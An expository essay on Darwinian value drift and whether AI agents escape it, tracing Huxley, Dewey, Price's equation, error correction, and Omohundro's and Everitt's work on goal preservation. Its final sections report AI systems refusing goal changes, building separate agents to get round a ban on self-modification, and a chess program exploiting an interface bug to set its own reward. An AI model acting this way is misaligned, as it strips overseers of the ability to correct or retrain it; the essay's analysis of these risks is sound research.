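# Whether AI agents that preserve their goals escape Darwinian value drift

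## The Victorian dispute over evolution and ethics, and the argument that values must drift

Value drift occurs when the values that guide powerful agents change lastingly in ways the earlier agents would not have endorsed on reflection. The agents may be people, states, firms or AI systems. For nearly as long as Darwinism has existed, people have worried that where agents vary, multiply and compete, those whose values help them spread will eventually outnumber the rest and control the world, whatever anyone had wanted.

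AI agents make this worry more serious but also give some reason to doubt it, because they differ from organisms in four ways. They can be copied exactly, and they can pass on what they have learned to their successors. They may also be able to protect their goals deliberately and make binding agreements. Whether any of these differences stops values from drifting depends on which step of the argument it undermines. Writers in the 1890s were already disputing most of those steps, using gardens and colonies as examples.

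### Huxley's garden

In May 1893 the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, gave the Romanes lecture at Oxford, titled *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that the "cosmic process" and the "ethical process" oppose each other. The cosmic process is evolution in nature at large, and its main feature among living things is the struggle for existence. The ethical process is the growth of law, custom and conscience that holds a society together. Success in the struggle for existence requires ruthless self-assertion, whereas ethics requires self-restraint and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it or running away from it.

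Huxley aimed much of the lecture at people who looked to evolution for moral guidance. He granted that evolution may well explain where the moral sentiments came from, but it produced the immoral ones too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. He also argued that the fittest are not necessarily the best, because fitness depends on conditions, which need not suit anyone's ideals. If the hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and diatoms, which are microscopic algae.

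The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (August 1893), found the prospect gloomy. He feared that if humanity is a small world pitted against a large one, "the microcosm may get the worst of it". He also complained that Huxley had not fully explained his meaning. Huxley had held back because, as he wrote in April to George Romanes, the lecture's founder, expanding the final pages would raise the danger of "open collision" with religious orthodoxy on one side and the philosopher Herbert Spencer on the other.

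Huxley gave a fuller statement a year later, in the Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894). It begins with a patch of the Sussex downs that he had walled off and made into a garden. Wild plants adjust to their conditions, whereas the gardener adjusts the conditions to suit his plants. He clears the native growth, brings in foreign species, gives each plant room and keeps off the frost. Once he stops, the walls decay and the weeds come back, and after "a century or two" little is left but foundations. In the meantime, gorse replaces the roses rather than the roses turning into gorse.

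Huxley then imagined a colony under an administrator as far above human beings as they are above their cattle. This ruler would suppress the struggle between colonists, guarantee each of them a living, and raise the proportion of people with courage, industry and co-operative intelligence. The colony would be a true Eden, but it "would have its serpent", because well-fed colonists multiply. When the colony can no longer expand, either the fierce struggle starts again or the administrator gets rid of the surplus people, as a gardener pulls up excess plants.

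Huxley thought no real government could steer human evolution by choosing who reproduces, and his reasons bear on any such scheme. First, the selectors would not know whom to choose. Even the keenest judge of character, shown a hundred boys and girls under fourteen, would have no chance of picking out those who will make useful citizens. Many of the qualities that matter appear only under the difficulties of adult life, and by then people have had children. He compared a society that tried to breed itself to pigeons acting as their own Sir John Sebright, a celebrated breeder. Second, he argued that sympathy holds human societies together, and that people who grow used to contemplating the removal of the weak are unlikely to have much sympathy left. So he confined the "gardening of men by themselves" to improving the conditions in which people live.

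### Spencer's optimism and Dewey's reply

Spencer had been arguing for decades that evolution itself produces moral conduct. He defined conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends, and thought it evolves as bodies do. Creatures first become better at preserving themselves, then at raising their young. At the highest stage, people achieve their own ends without preventing others from achieving theirs, and also help them. Spencer thought war and want hold this stage back, because in a world full of suffering a sympathetic person feels mostly pain. As suffering recedes, sympathy brings more pleasure than pain and so it grows, until people help strangers about as spontaneously as parents now care for children. He expected even population pressure to ease, because fertility would fall as minds developed.

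If Spencer were right, people could simply wait instead of fighting the cosmic process. But his forecast relied less on selection than it seems to. He thought change would come mainly from the discipline of social life, which would gradually reshape people's feelings, and that their descendants would inherit the habits. He also expected the good outcome only after war had died out and fertility had dropped, when the fiercest forms of competition would be gone. He gave no reason to think that kindness would prevail if they continued.

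The American philosopher John Dewey, in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), accepted Huxley's garden analogy but argued that the gardener does not work against nature. He "utilizes one part of this state in order to control another part". The sunlight and moisture he arranges may be foreign to that plot of ground, but they are ordinary in nature as a whole. Huxley largely agreed. He had conceded in a note to the lecture that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution, as the governor is part of the steam engine whose speed it limits. In the Prolegomena he added the example of a man pulling a string apart, whose two arms oppose each other but draw their energy from the same source. The fact that the gardener is a product of nature does not show whether his garden will last.

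Dewey also argued that the conditions that decide who is fit now include society itself, with its habits, demands and ideals, so that "the unfit is practically the anti-social". He imagined the leader of an early tribe arguing against killing the sick and the old. The leader says that caring for them is a burden today, but that it will teach the tribe foresight and loyalty, and no tribe without those qualities will be able to withstand one that has them. In such a case, kindness also helps the tribe prevail over its rivals.

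Perhaps it often is. Dewey went further, though, and held that "the only standard we have of the best" is whatever maintains the whole of the existing conditions. It is hard to see how anyone could ever detect value drift by that standard. If competition slowly replaced a society's ideals, the new ideals would be part of the new conditions, and the winners would be the best by definition. Dewey could answer that a winner who tears down existing ideals has not maintained the conditions. But then somebody has to maintain them, which is the gardener's role.

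### Did they think selection was still acting on values?

In 1893 Huxley wrote, "Men in society are undoubtedly subject to the cosmic process." He argued that people multiply and compete for the means of support, and that this struggle tends to eliminate those who adapt less well, though its influence shrinks as civilisation advances.

By 1894 Huxley had almost reversed this view. He argued in the Prolegomena that once a society secures everyone's means of existence, the struggle for existence between its members is over, and that in the most civilised societies it "can play no important part". English civilisation had changed enormously since the Tudors, but he saw no sign that people's innate qualities, "physical, intellectual, and moral", had changed substantially in four or five centuries. Victorians competed instead for the means of enjoyment. Some of the poorest did starve, but he estimated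 that the poorest made up at most a twentieth of the population, and they had children before they died. He compared this to a sheep breeder leaving the worst fifty of a thousand sheep on a barren common until the weakest starved, then returning the survivors to the flock.

Dewey objected that Huxley was inconsistent, since ethics should not still face "a tenacious and powerful enemy" if the struggle has died out. The objection is only partly fair. In that passage, Huxley meant inherited human nature, which millions of years of earlier selection had produced and which could persist after that selection ended. But the lecture also describes a struggle that continues to eliminate people, which conflicts with the later verdict that it had "little, or no, selective operation".

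In the 1894 text, the more careful of the two, Huxley wrote that even if one polity governed the whole human race with perfect justice, the tendency for overpopulation to revive the struggle for existence "will remain". His considered view, then, was that a society suspends selection on moral qualities only for as long as it can guarantee everyone a living. Guive Assadi raises the same doubt about modern prosperity in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Incomes are now far above subsistence, so people can indulge values that bring no competitive advantage. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually use up the surplus.

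Huxley also allowed that selection might still act between societies. He suspected that any recent selection had come through military and industrial wars with other nations, and he called its direction a question "not easy to answer". In one extreme case, though, he thought values clearly decide who wins. People who strictly observed the golden rule, and so refused to punish wrongdoers or resist enemies, would have to accept that "other people will be masters of the earth".

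Dewey said most plainly that selection still operates in human society. He wrote that it is "active as never before", and he counted as selection not only the trial by death but also a trial by "the success or failure of special acts". Schools and public opinion encourage some ways of acting and repress others, which does within one lifetime what used to take many generations. Dewey saw no difference in principle between the two trials, but one difference matters for values. The trial by death replaces agents that have some values with agents that have others, while in the trial of acts the same agent survives and comes to behave differently, and perhaps to want different things.

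### Selection without scarcity

In biology, selection is a change in a population's make-up that happens because members with some traits multiply or survive better than members with others. Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent gains copies or resources relative to other types. Strength and merit matter to fitness only if they affect that rate.

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short statement of what selection requires. Individuals must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (inheritance). While Lewontin's conditions hold, the population will evolve. The conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. They also don't specify what the individuals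 are, and Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells and whole populations.

Huxley's slightly different list named variation, conditions that favour some variations over others, and the tendency of all living things to multiply beyond their means of support. Without this last condition, the struggle for existence would vanish. Lewontin showed that selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, neither takes anything from the other, but the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. So an administrator who feeds all the colonists ends the struggle between them but may not end selection. To do that, he would also have to control how fast each kind of colonist multiplies, as the gardener does when he restricts the spread of his plants.

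The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, refined the conditions in ways that matter for artificial agents. Lewontin had required fitness itself to be heritable, but the argument only needs the trait to be heritable. If tall people have more children and height runs in families, height will increase in the next generation even if tallness brings no advantage by then. Parents and offspring need only resemble each other more than individuals picked at random do, and perfect resemblance always suffices. The variation need not be random either. Selection can act on variation that somebody has steered in a useful direction, so being designed does not exempt AI agents, although selection may then explain less of the result.

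He also gave a case that shows why fitness has to be a rate. Individuals of two types split into two faithful copies, type A every day and type B every two days. The two types have the same number of offspring per individual, but if there is one of each at the start, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days.

In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, nobody reproduces. Some individuals of each type die, but the Bs die at a higher rate because they resist disease less well, so the proportions shift. Godfrey-Smith is inclined not to call this natural selection, since nothing has passed to a new generation. The name hardly matters for the question of who holds power, because the overall character of a fixed population of ageless agents that never copied themselves would still change if those with certain values went bankrupt more often.

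### Two ways for values to drift

A change of values is not always drift. When people give up a prejudice after learning more about its victims, their earlier selves might well have approved had they known the same facts. The definition of value drift excludes such cases by covering only changes that earlier agents "would not have endorsed on reflection". This test is difficult to apply, because nobody can be certain what earlier agents would have concluded with more time and knowledge. But without some such test, either every moral improvement would count as a loss or, as with Dewey's standard, no lasting change could count as a loss.

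Drift can happen in two ways. Change within a lineage occurs when an agent, its copies or its successors come to hold different values from the original. Change in shares occurs when agents with some values gain numbers or resources faster than others, without any agent changing its values. Assadi draws a similar distinction between changes in what actors prefer and changes in which actors dominate, and one of his examples, the rise of agriculture, involved both. Farmers could feed more people from the same land and tended to win fights over it. Some hunter-gatherers died or were driven off, which reduced their share, while others took up farming and so changed their own way of life. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this result if they had been offered the choice.

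### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the modern argument can be short.

1. Agents differ in their values.
2. Successors inherit values imperfectly or in altered form.
3. Values affect fitness.
4. Nobody stops the competition.

Therefore the values that guide powerful agents move, over time, towards whatever spreads best.

In premise 4, "competition" has to cover any unequal growth that nobody offsets, whether or not the agents ever fight over anything. Bacteria in surplus broth, for example, can grow at different rates without fighting over food.

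The argument does not need all four premises to show that shares change, because they can change even when inheritance is perfect. Suppose that each type of agent copies its values without error and grows at its own steady rate. Let *p* be a type's share of the total, *r* its growth rate, and *R* the population's average growth rate, weighted by shares. The type's share then changes at the rate *p*(*r* − *R*), so types that grow faster than average gain share and slower ones lose it. *R* rises at a rate equal to the variance of the growth rates, so it keeps rising until the fastest-growing type makes up nearly the whole population, even though no agent has changed its values.

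Value drift can be slow. Suppose agents who reinvest nearly everything hold 1% of the world's wealth and grow it at 3% a year, while agents who spend more on other things hold the remaining 99% and grow it at 2%. The reinvestors would hold half of all wealth after about 460 years and 99% after about 920. This assumes the gap in growth rates stays fixed for centuries, which few real gaps do. But the example uses only premises 1, 3 and 4 and reliable inheritance. The mix of values, weighted by wealth, would stay the same if all agents had the same values, if values did not affect growth, or if an authority taxed away the extra percentage point each year.

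Premise 2 works against this route. If copies took their values at random, a fast-growing type would have no lasting line of descendants to gain share, and Lewontin's third condition would fail. Premise 2 matters instead for change within a lineage. Copying errors, retraining or persuasion can leave a successor wanting something its predecessor did not. These changes may have no particular direction by themselves, but premises 3 and 4 give them one, because the altered lines that happen to spread better are the ones that grow. The changes also introduce new values, and without them selection could only sort the values that existed at the start.

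Several writers have revived the argument with future technology in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that unguided evolution among advanced minds could eliminate much of what makes life worth living, and that preventing this would require a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level. The economist Robin Hanson had made a related argument in 1998 that space colonists who put all their resources into further colonisation outrun those who keep some for other purposes. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, generalised the pattern in 2014 to any competition in which giving up something valuable brings an advantage, since those who refuse to give it up fall behind those who do. In 2020 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used the term "value erosion" for the wearing away of human values by this kind of competition. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center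 for AI Safety, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI systems in 2023 and concluded that selection would tend to favour selfish ones.

Those who think AI agents might escape each deny a particular premise. Exact copying is an objection to premise 2. Assadi lists several features of software that support this objection: error correction can keep complicated values intact indefinitely, AI systems need not age or die, and if their goals shift, somebody may be able to restore the earlier ones. Goal preservation, an agent's deliberate effort to keep the things it wants for their own sake unchanged in itself, its copies and its successors, is a second objection to premise 2. It covers cases that accurate copying cannot, such as an agent that rewrites itself or designs a replacement.

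The ability to pass on what one has learned bears mainly on premise 3. If an agent can learn a useful skill from a rival and pass it on to all its successors, success may come to depend on skills that any agent can acquire, whatever its values. But values can be passed on in the same way, and if they are, premise 2 becomes more plausible. Binding agreements are an objection to premise 4, since agents that can commit themselves might agree to end the competition or fix its terms.

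None of the four differences weakens premise 1 much. Rival developers may build agents for different customers and purposes, and exact copying then preserves whatever variation the agents began with. Exact copying would rule out variation only if every agent descended from a single original.

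## What exact copying prevents and what it leaves

Exact copying is the easiest to check of the four ways in which AI agents differ from organisms, because engineers can already copy digital files almost without error. It is relevant to premise 2, that successors inherit values imperfectly. If an agent's values are stored in a file and every copy matches the original, copying errors cannot change those values.

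### How digital copies stay exact

A computer stores a file as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. A slightly weak 1 still reads as a 1, and the machine writes it out again at full strength. Small disturbances therefore don't build up from copy to copy, as they do when you photocopy a photocopy. Only a disturbance large enough to flip a bit changes the file, and redundancy can correct most of those errors.

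The simplest kind of redundancy is to store each bit several times and use the majority value. If there are five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the majority is wrong only when at least three copies are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 cases. With three copies it happens about once in 3,400 cases, and with seven about once in 2.9 million, so each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold. If the system regularly compares the copies and rewrites any that differ from the majority, errors have little time to accumulate.

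Error-correcting codes can give the same protection as storing everything five times, using less storage. In a code that the mathematician Richard Hamming published in 1950, three check bits protect four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s, and the pattern of failed checks identifies the bit that flipped. This takes seven bits, whereas storing the data three times takes twelve. Claude Shannon proved that, for long messages, the right code can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while multiplying the storage by only a modest constant.

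An agent also has to run, and an error early in a long calculation can spoil everything after it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a Forethought report on how long AI-run institutions could last, describes a remedy from John von Neumann's work in the 1950s. Engineers split the calculation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and feed the most common output into the next part. Each equal addition of hardware cuts the error rate by a constant factor, so keeping the overall error rate steady over *w* operations requires the hardware per operation to grow only in proportion to log(*w*). Going from a million operations to a trillion doubles the logarithm, so each operation needs about twice as much hardware.

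None of this helps if an earthquake destroys the whole data centre. The Forethought report proposes keeping copies far apart and replacing any that a disaster destroys. Such disasters are rare and easy to notice, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could eliminate every copy.

These methods assume that the data are discrete, which is true of nearly all AI systems today. They also assume that errors are independent, which is reasonable for stray bit flips but fails whenever one cause affects many copies at once. If a faulty update reaches all five copies, there is no correct majority to restore them. A majority vote also cannot distinguish the original values from the values that most copies happen to contain. If an intruder rewrites three of the five copies, the vote will overwrite the two unaltered copies.

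### Mutation in DNA and Eigen's error threshold

DNA is digital too, with four letters instead of two. Cells proofread it as they copy it, but some errors still get through. In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of a 28-member family and estimated that each child has 98 to 206 new mutations. The parents' egg and sperm cells contribute single-letter changes at a rate of 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, or about one in 85 million.

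At that rate, a copy of an AI model with 100 billion 16-bit numbers would contain about 19,000 flipped bits. Ordinary copying software makes far fewer errors because it computes a short fingerprint of the original and of the copy, and sends the file again if the fingerprints differ.

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that the error rate also limits how much information evolution can maintain in a genome. Beyond that limit, called the error threshold, the population in Eigen's model no longer stays close to its best sequence and disperses among many others (Wilke 2005, *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*).

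Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduced the idea to two types, with the fitter type mutating into the less fit one. The long-run outcome depends on each type's replacement rate, which is its number of offspring multiplied by the fraction that carry no mutation. Suppose the fitter type has three offspring to the other's two, but mutates twice as often. If 20% of its offspring mutate and 10% of the other's do, it leaves 2.4 unmutated offspring against 1.8 and persists. At 50% and 25%, both types leave 1.5, which is the threshold. At higher mutation rates, the fitter type disappears, even though it still has more offspring.

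Longer sequences are more likely to contain a copying error, because each letter can be miscopied. If each letter is miscopied with probability *u*, a sequence of *L* letters is copied intact with a probability of about e^(−*uL*). A sequence that reproduces twice as fast as its mutants can persist only if at least half its copies are intact, so *L* has to stay below about 0.69/*u*. That limit is about 69 letters at an error rate of 1%, and about 690,000 at one in a million. This creates a puzzle about the origin of life, which the article *Hypercycle* describes as a vicious circle. Early molecules needed proteins to copy themselves accurately, but the instructions for such proteins were too long to survive inaccurate copying.

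Whether the threshold exists depends on how fitness varies between sequences, and Wilke cites a proof by Wagner and Krall that it cannot occur if some mutations are lethal. Where it does apply, digital copying removes the limit almost entirely. An agent can pass on detailed values as reliably as simple ones, even if specifying the detailed values takes a whole mind.

Exact copying also removes a possible advantage of crude values. At high mutation rates, a sequence that reproduces quickly can lose to a slower one whose mutants do nearly as well as it does. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. By analogy, if AI agents copied themselves carelessly, simple values might spread just because they tolerate errors.

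Wilke also finds that when the mutation rate in the same equations falls to zero, the fitter type takes over completely. For anyone who hopes to stop value drift, this is worse than continued mutation, which keeps producing members of the less fit type, so some always remain.

### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price, who came to evolutionary theory from chemistry, published an equation in 1970 that separates what selection does to a population from what imperfect transmission does. For a trait *z*, the simplest complete version is:

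change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

To apply it to values, let *z* be 1 for an agent that holds a particular value and 0 for an agent that doesn't. The average of *z* is then the share of agents that hold the value. The other symbols are:

- *w* is an agent's relative fitness, meaning its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution, so *w* averages 1 across the population.
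- Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the selection term. It is positive if agents that hold the value leave more descendants than average, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the value makes no difference.
- Δ*z* is the difference between an agent's trait and the average trait of its descendants.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the transmission term. It averages these differences over all the parents, giving more weight to those with more descendants.

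The derivation starts with each agent's share of the population. If agent *i* makes up a fraction *q*ᵢ of the population, its descendants make up a fraction *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ of the next generation and have an average trait of *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ. The new population average is therefore E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Subtracting the old average, E(*z*), leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Because *w* averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of *w* and *z*.

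Suppose half the agents in a population hold some value and have a relative fitness of 1.1, while the rest have 0.9. The selection term is 0.05, so with perfect copying their share would rise from 50% to 55%. But if one in ten of these agents' descendants loses the value, the transmission term is −0.055, and the share falls to 49.5% even though selection favours the value.

The selection term measures changes in lineages' shares of the population, and the transmission term measures changes within lineages. As Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*, the transmission term covers every change other than changes in shares. It therefore includes learning and redesign as well as copying errors. Gardner also stresses that the equation is an identity. Because it is true of any population, it cannot predict where values will go unless the fitnesses and the changes in transmission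 are supplied.

If copying is exact and nothing else alters the agents, Δ*z* is zero for every agent and the transmission term disappears. Errors in opposite directions could also average to zero, but unlike exact copying, they would create new variety for selection to act on later.

Exact copying does not change the selection term. Gardner notes that this term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to the trait. Exact copying does not change the slope or reduce the variance, so selection continues until one type has taken over or the value stops affecting growth.

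### Selection without errors, and errors without selection

Two simple cases show how differently the terms behave. In the first, copying is perfect, and agents with a certain value, like the reinvestors in the earlier example, start at 1% of the population and grow 1% faster per generation than everyone else. The ratio of agents with the value to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.01 each generation. Agents with the value reach half the population after ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 462 generations, and 99% after about 924. Their share rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first generation, but by the halfway mark it is rising about 25 times as fast.

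In the other case, all agents grow at the same rate, but each generation a copy has a 0.1% chance of losing the value, and no copy ever regains it. If every agent holds the value at the start, the share that still holds it after *n* generations is 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 462 generations and 40% after 924. Exact copying would prevent all of this loss, but not the takeover in the first case.

Suppose the fast-growing agents have their 1% advantage but also lose their value at 0.1% per generation. They multiply by 1.01 × 0.999, or about 1.009, relative to the rest, so they still spread. They level off at about 90% of the population because copying errors keep turning some of their descendants into slower growers. If the loss rate were above the error threshold, here about 0.99%, they would disappear. With perfect copying, they would take over the whole population.

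Whether better copying protects a value depends partly on how fast its holders multiply. It helps a value whose holders multiply as fast as their rivals but that copying errors would otherwise have eliminated. When a value's holders multiply more slowly, better copying prevents errors that would lose the value, but it also prevents errors in copying rival values that would have created new holders.

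### Yudkowsky's argument that copying is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that people are too quick to predict evolution wherever they see competition. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger held that selection pressure exists as long as resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how strong that pressure would be.

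Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies. But a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, partly because the parent's chief executive cannot be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations before its effects fade. DNA is copied accurately enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations, after which another gene that depends on it can arise. Yudkowsky accepted that bankruptcy weeds out incompetent firms, but credited human designers with nearly all the complex features of successful firms.

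He then considered nanodevices, tiny machines that would build copies of themselves from individual atoms. These could copy their instructions perfectly. Yudkowsky supported a proposal to encrypt the instructions so that a single flipped bit would scramble all of them and produce a broken device rather than a mutant. The book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also recommends strict copying fidelity to keep artificial replicators from evolving.

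A fault in the machinery might still pass from one device to the next without any change to the instructions. But Yudkowsky expected such faults to make little difference to the rate of copying. In his example, a fault shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. If all the devices reproduce at nearly the same rate, the covariance in Price's equation is close to zero. The devices would also run out of atoms after a few generations. After that, selection could continue only if a substantial fraction of them kept dying and making room for others.

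He concluded that evolution can produce complex adaptations only under several demanding conditions. Things must replicate, and they must vary substantially both in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. Those characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and inheritance must be accurate over many generations. New individuals must regularly make up a significant part of the breeding population, and all of this must continue for many rounds.

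AI agents seem to meet more of these conditions than either of Yudkowsky's examples. They can copy themselves as accurately as his nanodevices, but they vary more because rival developers build them differently. They may also differ enormously in how much they reproduce, since one agent might run in millions of copies while a developer withdraws another within months. Processors are limited, so some agents may have to die before others can run, but this is no obstacle because stopping one agent frees its processor almost at once.

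A beneficial mutation usually begins in one individual and often dies out by bad luck. Yudkowsky put its chance of spreading through the whole population at roughly twice its advantage, or 6% for a gene with a 3% advantage. A new type of agent can largely avoid this risk because a developer can launch it in a million copies.

The condition most open to doubt is that values and reproduction stay correlated. If customers reward an agent's values one year and punish them the next, the losses will partly cancel the gains. If all capable agents pursue growth equally well, whatever their ultimate goals, their values may hardly affect their growth.

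Yet values could still drift even if AI agents failed some of Yudkowsky's conditions, because his conditions are for building complex adaptations. In the 462-generation case, selection only changes how common each value is among those that existed from the start, which takes much less than building an eye or a wing. A commenter on the essay made a similar objection using nanodevices that stop replicating when a separate circuit shuts them off. If one device loses that circuit and passes the defect on, its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection.

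Despite this objection, Yudkowsky is still right to insist on numbers. A type that starts at 1% of the population and has a 1% growth advantage would make up only about 1.1% after ten generations. With a 50% advantage, it would reach half the population in between 11 and 12 generations. An argument that selection must eventually change values is therefore worth little without some estimate of how much growth rates differ and how many rounds of copying will take place before resources run out or somebody intervenes.

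### What exact copying leaves

Exact copying preserves whatever variety exists at the start, including any values that a careless developer got wrong, so faster-growing types can still displace the rest. Unlike an extinct species, a type that has stopped running can be restarted if somebody has kept its file. But to regain its influence, it would need resources that might by then belong to its competitors.

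Exact copying also doesn't prevent deliberate redesign. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, says that the average transmission term for genes is usually about zero because cells copy DNA without regard to what it encodes and mutations are random with respect to function. People who pass on culture, by contrast, tend to change it in a consistent direction because they have purposes and habits of their own.

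You cannot tell from the direction of a change whether selection caused it. Nettle illustrated this with three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learned from five earlier ones. Songs became simpler and more predictable in all three. In the first, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, which is selection. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but tended to simplify what they heard. In the third, selection favoured complexity because the most elaborate singers attracted the most learners, but learners forgot so much of the difficult passages that songs still became simpler. The three curves look almost the same.

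AI development is more like the singers than like DNA. A developer can run a million perfect copies of one model and then replace them all with a newly trained successor that has somewhat different values. The original file may survive intact in storage, but no agent runs on it anymore. The perfect copies add nothing to the transmission term in Price's equation, so all of it comes from the replacement. If developers keep changing their agents in whatever way wins the most customers, redesign will push values in the same direction as selection would, and probably faster.

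A developer could refuse to make such changes, but rivals could keep improving their agents. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* warns that machines free to evolve would probably gain capabilities faster than centrally planned ones, and that designers have to resist the temptation to let them. A developer who froze its agents' values by freezing the agents themselves would face the same temptation.

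Even without redesign, exact copies can become different once they start work, because they may serve different users, read different documents and store different memories. The Forethought report acknowledges this when discussing whether something like a computer virus could evolve within an AI civilisation. Error correction could reduce low-level copying errors to effectively zero, but agents would still vary because of their different contexts and histories. The report predicts that this variation would be fairly small, and suggests that frequent resets to an earlier state could reduce it further. That seems plausible for agents that do short, routine tasks, but less so for an agent that spends years running a company or a research programme, because a reset would also erase much of what makes it useful.

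Copying a file exactly does not guarantee that an agent keeps its goal. Error correction ensures that a computer carries out its operations correctly, and learning is one of those operations. If an agent reads a persuasive argument and comes to want something else, no bit has flipped by mistake, so there is no error to correct.

How serious this is depends on how the agent represents its goals. If it keeps them in a separate component that learning never changes, such as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, protecting that component may be enough. Human values, by contrast, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can alter. The Forethought report says that if advanced AI systems are similar, it is hard to be confident that new experiences will never shift their values.

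Even if the wording of a goal is preserved perfectly, an agent still has to interpret it. An agent with a permanent instruction to preserve democracy will eventually encounter institutions that nobody had imagined when its developers wrote the instruction. It will have to learn about them to apply the instruction, and it may be unclear whether its later judgements follow the old goal or depart from it.

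Majority voting can help with some of this. If a thousand copies have slightly different experiences and a few drift at random, the rest can outvote them. But this works only if the copies drift independently. If the same argument or the same kind of work shifts them all in one direction, they will vote for the changed value. Comparing them with a stored original might expose the change, provided that somebody, or the agent itself, wants to check.

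## Why an agent would protect its goals, and whether it could

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to check that its copies and successors still share that goal. If it acts on that reason and is competent enough, its lineage might keep the same goal through years of learning and redesign. But an agent might lack that reason, or have it and still fail to preserve the goal.

### Omohundro's argument

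In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that unless somebody deliberately counteracts certain tendencies, sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have them, including a tendency to protect their goals. He explained the reasoning in a short talk in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

The argument starts with a system that takes whatever actions it expects will best achieve its goal. Once the system is capable enough, those actions include changing its own software. The effects of these changes would last for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to make improvements, such as a faster algorithm, and an equally strong reason to be careful not to alter its goal, even subtly.

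The system decides whether to change its goal before the change happens, so it judges the change by its present goal. Suppose it values books, and someone proposes a modification that would make it want to burn them. The system would refuse because it predicts that the modification would leave fewer books, even though the modified system might be pleased with the result.

Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything, and to write their goals down explicitly. Future versions will also modify themselves, and they can serve the present goals only if they know exactly what those goals are. He thought the systems would write their goals as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent whose preferences don't fit any such function can waste its resources. If you prefer being in Memphis to New York, New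 York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you will keep driving in circles and paying for petrol.

He also doubted that designers could avoid the issue by forbidding self-modification, because a system that would benefit from a forbidden change could build a separate agent to do the work.

Omohundro listed three exceptions to this argument and considered two of them unlikely. In one, the utility function refers to itself. For example, a system that wants its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible should rewrite that function. In the other, the function takes up so much storage that the system deletes parts it never expects to use.

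The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, later a co-author of the Forethought report, is more important because competition produces it. An agent may threaten to retaliate against an attacker even if doing so would ruin it, but the attacker may not believe the threat, since retaliation achieves nothing once deterrence has failed. If the agent rewrites itself to value retaliation for its own sake and shows its rivals the new code, the threat becomes credible. The change has to be real, because a rival who suspects that the agent will later switch back has less to fear. The agent therefore serves its present goals by changing them. A population of agents that all reasoned this way could end up valuing revenge, although none of them had wanted a world of vengeful agents.

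### Which agents would leave their goals alone

Omohundro's reasoning assumes that an agent can foresee how a change will affect it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states explicitly that the agent must care only about maximising its utility function and be intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves what happens when an agent meets such conditions and when it doesn't. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be its current one. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the utility of all future steps, multiplying each successive one by a further factor of γ (a number below 1), so that later steps count for less. The total therefore cannot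 exceed 1/(1 − γ).

One example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. The question is whether the program should type that command.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10, and the program normally earns an average utility of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. If it used the command, it would have no reason to play well and might earn only 0.01 per step by its original standard, or 0.1 in total. Its decision depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and on whose moves it expects.

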